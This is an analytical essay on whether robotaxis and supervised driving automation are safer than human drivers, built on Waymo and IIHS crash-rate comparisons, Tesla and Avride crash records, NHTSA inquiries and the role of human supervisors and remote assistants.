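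Waymo's researchers have put earlier versions of this work through peer review. They published a comparison covering 7.1 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024. A later one, which the journalist Hawkins reported on, extended to 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Peer reviewers can judge whether the method is sound, but they don't normally audit the company's records.

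### The independent study

In July 2026, IIHS published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They kept 736 crashes after removing hundreds of duplicates and excluding incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or there had been no real crash.

The researchers then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed and no if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 89 of them involved Waymo's vehicles, 64 of which had no human driver.

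Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. This is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, the reduction is probably between 60% and 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although the two studies cover different periods and define the crashes differently.

The results by city are less uniform:

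| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. IIHS arrived at a different figure, probably in part because it counted all crashes worth reporting, most of which are minor, while Waymo counted injury crashes and adjusted its benchmark for the streets its cars use.

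The weak point of the IIHS method is that researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so its advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139. They may even have understated the advantage, because they counted every driverless crash that seemed worth reporting but only the human crashes that somebody did report.

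Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of cars driven by humans. Some phantom braking may still occur, but apparently not enough to make these collisions more common than with human drivers. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

A 68% reduction is about twice what IIHS expected in 2020 from better perception and sobriety alone. This suggests that Waymo's cars also make safer choices, such as keeping to the speed limit. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 estimate covered crashes that were more serious and assumed that no human drivers were left on the road.

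### Whether Waymo's data can be trusted

Waymo has an interest in these results, and even the IIHS study uses Waymo's mileage figures. The law requires companies to report crashes, and NHTSA can act if the reports are inconsistent, but companies don't have to disclose how far they drive. If Waymo overstated its mileage, its crash rate would look lower than it is.

However, the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses as a benchmark is 5.6 times its own reported rate, so the company would have to claim 5.6 times its real mileage to hide a record no better than that of human drivers. Waymo also publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports it uses, so other researchers can check which ones it selected.

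Waymo's choices about what to count deserve more attention than the possibility of fraud. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other. The comparison is consistent, because police data would not list an untouched human-driven car either, but it doesn't measure all the harm that either kind of driver causes. Waymo also classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The total includes only about three serious crashes, so a few unknown cases could change the percentage noticeably, though they could hardly reverse it.

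### Average drivers and careful drivers

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but argues that "safer than humans" is too low a standard. The human average includes people who drive drunk, asleep or texting, so a robotaxi could beat it while driving worse than a careful person. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state safety officials, argues, however, in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that is deadly.

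To find out whether robotaxis reduce crashes today, it makes sense to compare them with the people who actually drive. But someone deciding how well a robotaxi ought to drive can reasonably set a higher standard.

Drunk and distracted drivers probably don't account for all of Waymo's advantage. In the 2020 IIHS study, crashes due only to poor perception or to incapacitation made up 33% of the total. Without them, the human rate would fall from 4.06 to about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be about half of that. This estimate is rough because the 33% comes from older and more serious crashes.

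### The collision in Santa Monica

After a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl on 23 January 2026, a dispute arose over what a careful person would have done. At about 8:30 in the morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and was empty. It turned left into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite direction at a stop sign.

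NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The girl got out of the last car in the queue, moved to the front of it and hurried across the street through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, and it hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A Waymo remote assistance agent called the emergency services.

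NHTSA (2026) instead described the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV. The difference matters because a driver should expect children to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time.

Waymo said its car detected the girl immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Citing its "peer-reviewed model", the company also said a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026).

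The physics of braking helps to test this. If a car brakes steadily, its speed at impact follows from:

*w*² = *u*² − 2 × *a* × *d*

Here *u* is the speed before braking, *w* is the speed at impact, *a* is the deceleration and *d* is the distance over which the car brakes. Waymo's car reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The human in the model would have reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93, and so would have braked over little more than a third of the distance that Waymo's car did. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the human would have braked over 1.3 metres and Waymo's car over 3.6 metres. The human's brakes would have taken effect about 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's.

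An ADS could plausibly react 0.3 seconds faster than an attentive person, so Waymo's claim is believable as a statement about reaction time. But "in the same situation" presumably means that the human was also driving at 17 mph. A driver who noticed the school and the queue might have slowed down before the girl appeared.

The car would have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. It had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier. At 15 mph, the same steady braking over the same distance would have stopped it, assuming the girl stepped out equally far ahead, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. A person who had slowed to 10 mph would almost certainly have stopped too, even with slower reactions.

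The speed limit at the site of the collision was 25 mph. A driver at that speed who started braking at the same point as Waymo's car would have hit the girl at about 19 mph. Waymo's car did better than many drivers obeying the limit would have, but perhaps worse than a cautious parent who knew the school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", which is a better question than how quickly it braked. The company's model can't show whether the car was cautious enough unless it also predicts how fast a careful person would have been driving.

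KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records. Two cases are too few for a comparison with human drivers.

### Deaths, freeways and other gaps in the evidence

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in one category, so its percentages don't include a separate death rate. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would be barely enough to show a death rate no higher than the national average. The national average also includes country roads and freeways, where the risk differs from that on city streets.

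The low rate of serious injuries is good indirect evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are usually of the same kinds as those that cause serious injuries. It is weaker evidence about rare failures that have no human equivalent, such as driving on with somebody under the car.

A larger gap is that Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't be used to defend the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. The company would need a separate benchmark for freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds and may have different causes.

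Crash counts also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash. Streetsblog mentions robotaxis blocking bicycle lanes and emergency vehicles, and illegally passing school buses. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, no crash database will record it. Human drivers block ambulances too, but nobody seems to have measured how often either does so per mile.

Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, are in about 13 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would be, and one fewer serious crash every eight days. Hidden harms, such as delays to emergency services, would have to be frequent and severe to outweigh that benefit. This seems unlikely, but the delays would be worth measuring.

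### Tesla's robotaxis

Teoh and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied. Their data include 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but crash rates can't be calculated without mileage. The evidence is therefore about Waymo and doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers.

Tesla's record shows how hard it is to generalise about the safety of driverless vehicles. Its Austin service had 14 reported crashes by January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate.

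Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers, but the size of the gap depends on whether unreported human crashes are counted. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports that human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles after correcting for unreported crashes. Tesla's cars crashed at about nine times the first rate and about 3.5 times the second.

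Both comparisons are unfair to Tesla, because its reports include trivial contacts. If 22% of its 14 crashes were worth reporting to the police, as in the IIHS data, it had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 260,000 miles. That is roughly the human rate in the IIHS study. However, Tesla's share may not be 22%, and three crashes are too few to establish a rate. A Tesla employee was also in the car to prevent crashes, so the record is weak evidence of how the software would have done alone.

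For almost a year, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. It released all 17 in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the software was not at fault in most of them, though a few were worrying. In two, a remote operator took over after the software got stuck or needed help, then drove the car into a fence or barricade at under 10 mph. Electrek (2026) later reported a third crash, in Houston, with a remote operator driving.

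Tesla's newer figures look much better. Tesla Mag's French article *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* summarises the company's safety report on 3.1 million miles driven without an employee on board, from 22 January to 18 October 2026. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over this distance and hit 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists.

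If human drivers average 9.1 injury crashes over that distance, the chance of having none is about 1 in 9,000. The pedestrian figure provides almost no evidence, because drivers who average 0.52 pedestrian collisions would have none 59% of the time.

Tesla's injury count includes only crashes in which its car made the first contact. It leaves out one in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, not far below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for Austin, which includes crashes that other people caused. Tesla's estimate may therefore include such crashes too, which would bias the comparison in Tesla's favour. Even if the fair human figure were half as large, a human-level driver would have only about a 1% chance of a clean record,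 so Tesla's result is still some evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers.

It may also reflect easy driving conditions. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* reports that the driverless rides are mostly at low speed, in limited areas and away from highways. In the 43 robotaxi crash reports then available, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. A benchmark from faster or busier roads would overstate Tesla's safety.

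On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. It probably did, unless the fleet grew very quickly. Tesla's online counter stood at 3.6 million driverless miles on 25 October and was rising by about 75,000 a day, which would have brought it to about 6.5 million by the announcement. A total that includes supervised miles can't show that the cars are safe without a person watching. IIHS wants better national data on crashes and mileage, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates for Tesla and every other operator.

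## Does a supervising human make the vehicle safer?

Tesla's mileage totals are hard to interpret partly because a person was supervising the car for some of the miles. How much a supervisor helps depends on their role, because roles differ in what the supervisor can see and how much time they have to act.

The duties of the Level 2 driver and the Level 3 user follow from the SAE levels. Companies also employ safety operators, who sit in the driver's seat during ADS testing or development, and remote assistants, who help cars over a network from an office.

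| Role | What the person sees | How soon they can act | Failures they can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising Level 2 | The road, if they are looking | A second or two, if attentive | Visible errors that develop slowly enough |
| Level 3 user | Perhaps a phone or a newspaper | Several seconds after a request | Problems that the ADS detects early, and obvious faults such as a burst tyre |
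| Safety operator | The road, if they are looking | A second or two, if attentive | As for the driver, with training in what tends to go wrong |
| Remote assistant | Camera images | Seconds, usually once the car has stopped | Cars that are stuck, and scenes the software can't interpret |

Only somebody who is already watching the road can catch an error that the software hasn't detected. If the ADS doesn't detect a pedestrian, it won't request a takeover to avoid them, so a Level 3 user who is reading won't look up. A remote assistant who only responds to requests from cars won't hear about the pedestrian either.

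### What a person can add

People are good at working out what an unfamiliar scene means. Most drivers who see highway patrol cars deliberately holding back traffic understand that they shouldn't pass, even if they have never seen this before, but a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass. One of the perception specialists interviewed in Sweden doubted that neural networks would match human drivers because of cases like this.

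A person also makes different mistakes from a neural network, which should make common-cause failures rarer. For example, a driver recognises someone in a wheelchair at once, while a network trained on few images of wheelchairs may not. But their mistakes aren't fully independent, because fog and low sun make objects harder for both to detect, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both.

Finally, police can question a driver after a crash, and a court can punish them. This accountability matters to victims, but it improves safety only if the prospect of punishment makes drivers more attentive, and it can't give them more time to react.

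### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument against relying on a human supervisor comes from "Ironies of Automation" (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator must also monitor the automated part. Experiments had already shown that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour. Operators' manual skills also fade, so they are out of practice when they have to take over in unusual conditions.

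Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues (2017), in *A human factors perspective on automated driving*, apply the argument to cars. They interviewed 12 researchers in April and May 2015 about how people would work with automated vehicles. The interviewees then revised the summaries of their own interviews, so the published statements are their considered opinions. Nine of the 12 belonged to the same European project and all were human factors researchers, so they do not represent experts in general.

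Neville Stanton pointed to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots didn't understand what was happening. Their inputs stalled the aircraft, and it never recovered. If trained pilots can become this confused, a car owner with no special training and only a few seconds to respond probably can too.

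Stanton preferred what he called background automation, in which the person drives and the software steps in when something goes wrong, as emergency braking does. The computer, rather than the driver, then does the tedious watching. He thought automated vehicles made sense only if drivers didn't have to supervise them and weren't liable for them.

Thierry Bellet, another of the 12, said that if drivers must be able to take over in critical situations, cars need larger gaps and lower speeds to give them time, so the road carries fewer cars than it does with manual driving.

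Bainbridge's argument implies that better software could make a supervised car more dangerous. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how:

| Dangerous errors by the software | Share the driver catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 hours | 99% | One every 1,000 hours |
| One every 100 hours | 80% | One every 500 hours |
| One every 1,000 hours | 50% | One every 2,000 hours |

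In the second row, the software is ten times better than in the first, but twice as many errors get through because the driver has relaxed. In the third row, the software has improved enough to make up for an even less attentive driver. That driver still halves the number of dangerous errors, so inattention alone doesn't justify removing the supervisor. Removal would be justified only if the supervisor also caused errors, for example by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to do the right thing.

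### Two hundred metres of motorway

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume driving when prompted, with no emergency. The drivers typically took about four and a half seconds if they had been monitoring the car and about six seconds if they had been reading a newspaper. The slowest took almost 26 seconds.

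At 130 km/h, the European limit for Level 3 driving, a car covers 36.1 metres per second. In six seconds, it travels:

36.1 × 6 ≈ 217 metres

In the slowest case, the car would travel more than 900 metres. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed in the earlier examples, it needs about 111 metres to stop. The ADS could have stopped the car with 100 metres to spare by the time a newspaper reader had taken over.

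People respond faster in an emergency, but not as well. In a simulator study by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds to deal with an obstacle decided sooner than those given seven, but generally drove worse. Takeover time measures only when a driver starts to steer or brake, which may be before they understand the traffic around them.

A takeover request therefore suits events that the ADS can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, but doesn't help with a sudden obstacle. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, normally gives the user at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to bring itself to a stop.

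### Avride's operators

Safety operators should supervise better than ordinary drivers, because supervising is their job and they expect faults, as the safety drivers interviewed for *Work with AI and Work for AI* did. But even an attentive operator may have too little time to intervene, and some operators, like the one in the Tempe crash, aren't attentive.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes 16 crashes involving cars run by Avride, a company whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. The crashes happened in Dallas and Austin and caused one alleged minor injury. NHTSA's staff watched videos of all 16. Some cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them. Others failed to slow down for stopped vehicles or hit stationary objects that partly blocked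 the lane.

According to Jones, in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, the reports mention an operator trying to intervene in only one of the crashes. The reports may leave out some attempts, and they don't show how often operators prevent crashes, because when an operator brakes in time, there is no crash to report. To judge the operators, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous errors the software made in total, and how many of them ended harmlessly because an operator took over.

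*Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* quotes Avride as saying that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users triggered many of the events. Low speed is only a partial defence because, although it limits the damage, it also gives an operator more time to stop the car before it hits something stationary.

For the lane changes, however, Avride stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 vehicles, that its ADS could steer abruptly towards the next lane and leave the operator "inadequate time to intervene effectively". If another car is one metre away to the side and the ADS moves the vehicle towards it at one metre per second, they collide after one second, which is about as long as an attentive operator needs to notice the movement and turn the wheel.

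Avride's main remedy was a set of software updates, released between January and March 2026, that limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the ADS identified a possible conflict with other traffic. These restrictions resemble the sanity checks described earlier, and they can act before the car starts moving sideways. A later update added collision warnings for the operator. A warning is useful if the operator has looked away, but it can't help much if the manoeuvre takes only a second.

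NHTSA opened its inquiry in May, after Avride had finished installing the main updates, so the 16 crashes don't show how well the restrictions work.

### Two inquiries into Full Self-Driving

Tesla's customers, who are mostly untrained, supervise far more automated driving than any company's employees do, and they do so on ordinary trips. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering about 2.9 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*). It had found 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In most of the incidents, the vehicle ran a red light or entered a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

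In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. A driver could easily relax once the car has stopped. If it then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, a driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops it within about 3 metres. A driver who glances at a phone and brakes hard after 4 seconds stops it after about 21 metres, probably in the path of crossing traffic.

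The attentive driver prevents this crash, so supervision can make the vehicle safer in such a case. The lane changes leave less time to react. NHTSA noted that some drivers had little notice or opportunity to intervene, and it is examining whether manoeuvres can be too sudden for even an attentive driver to correct. Many of the 58 incidents are complaints that allege a violation, and NHTSA has not yet said that the software has a defect.

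A second inquiry concerns fog, glare and airborne dust. Tesla's cars have software meant to detect when their cameras can't see well enough. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this software either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact in the nine crashes the agency reviewed, one of them fatal. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

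Drivers are supposed to watch the road whether or not they get a warning. But somebody who has relied on the software for months may assume it can cope with low sun, particularly if it gives no sign of trouble. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, raised the possibility that drivers hadn't known the conditions were impairing the software, or even known that they were responsible for intervening.

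In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators hadn't confirmed his account. If it is true, the driving software, the driver and the system meant to detect an inattentive driver all failed at once.

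Tesla's own figures, however, show fewer crashes per mile with supervised Full Self-Driving than with manual driving. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that cars using the supervised system travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with features such as emergency braking active. Drivers may use the system more on easy roads, so the true difference could be smaller. But these figures would be unlikely if the supervised system were much worse than a human driver.

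The comparison also doesn't show how much the supervising driver contributes. For that, researchers would have to compare the same software on the same roads with and without a supervisor. The nearest thing available is Tesla's report of 3.1 million robotaxi miles with no employee on board and no airbag deployments. At a rate of one deployment every 5.4 million miles, the chance of having none over that distance is:

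e^(−3.1 / 5.4) ≈ 56%

If removing the supervisor had tripled the rate of these crashes, there would still be about an 18% chance of seeing none. The record is therefore compatible with a supervisor preventing none of these crashes or two-thirds of them. Waymo's much longer record without a driver shows that a car with no human supervisor on board can crash less often than human drivers do, but Waymo uses different software and sensors.

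### Help from an office

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, too few to watch each car continuously. The agents mainly wait for a car to send them a question.

The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach those abroad, according to a letter from the company reported by The Verge. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250. A person takes seconds to study an unfamiliar scene, much longer than either delay, so moving all the agents to the United States would do little to help them prevent an imminent collision.

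Waymo's remote staff have little control over its cars. In Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters report, Waymo says its staff have never driven the cars remotely on US roads and that the cars can reject their suggestions. Some agents can make a stopped car move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training.

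Remote assistants are more useful after an incident. According to the NTSB, the agent who reported the collision with the girl in Santa Monica later directed the Waymo car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

A supervising human can also make a safe situation dangerous. One did so by giving the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, and Tesla's remote operators did so by driving cars into a fence and a barricade. In these cases the person added an error of their own, which is the main way a human in the loop can make a vehicle less safe.

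It is hard to tell from what companies disclose whether remote staff prevent more harm than they cause. Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and all of them refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to a report by his office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the companies differed in the qualifications they require and the network delay they accept. Only Waymo used staff overseas.

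Later filings in California show that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars there about 73 times an hour, day and night, from July to September. That number indicates how much the service depends on remote staff to keep cars moving, but not how much safety depends on them, because a car waiting for advice about a double-parked van may not be in anyone's way. A more useful filing would separate such cases from those in which a wrong answer could hurt someone, and would include the number of wrong answers.

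### Meaningful human control

A vehicle can be under meaningful human control without anyone's hands on the wheel. The idea first became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (Suryana, 2026), calls its two conditions *tracking*, which means that the vehicle responds to people's reasons, and *tracing*, which means that some person is answerable for what the vehicle does.

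For the car stuck behind a slow cyclist, the relevant reasons include those of the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmakers who prohibited crossing the line. A planner that leaves out any of these would do badly on tracking, even with somebody in the driver's seat.

A supervised car can fail both conditions. If it suddenly enters an oncoming lane, it isn't responding to anybody's reasons. If the driver didn't know they had to intervene, as NHTSA suspects of some Tesla drivers, it is hard to hold them fully responsible for what follows, regardless of their legal liability. A driverless car could in principle do better if its planner took account of the right reasons and a named person at the company understood its limits and took responsibility for them.

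Suryana implemented the first condition in software. Engineers write down people's reasons in a form a program can use, and a supervisory layer scores the planner's candidate trajectories against them. The layer works alongside existing planners like a checker, so human reasons can affect the car's behaviour without a person on board.

The second condition, tracing, is harder to test. In simulator experiments, driving data revealed something about tracking, but Suryana concludes that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A driver may have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road but still not feel responsible for what the car does. One of the propositions to be defended with the thesis is that operators will feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is right, making a Level 2 system smoother and more relaxing also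 weakens the driver's sense of responsibility.

Meaningful human control is more convincing as an account of responsibility than as a safety measure. It gives a good reason not to blame a supervisor who had one second to react. But holding an executive responsible doesn't stop the car for a pedestrian, so the car still needs software that does. Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that it is hard to trace. In the Austin case, the agent is partly responsible, and so are the people who decided how to train agents and when a car should rely on them.

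### Cars without a steering wheel

In 2015, Stanton advised supporting drivers rather than replacing them, unless a vehicle needed no human input and had no controls. Such vehicles now exist. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and in July 2026 the company received a US exemption for it, which allows a manufacturer to depart from specified parts of the country's safety standards. Those standards largely date from when every car had a driver.

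Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard. Commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns whether Tesla certified them properly, so a result in Tesla's favour wouldn't show that the software drives well.

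If a car has no steering wheel, a passenger can't take over at the wrong moment, and nobody can claim that a bored person in the front seat is a reliable backup. But if the software freezes in front of a fire station, a firefighter can't get in and drive the car away. NHTSA describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls, which may mean that staff can connect temporary ones, though someone would first have to bring them to the car.
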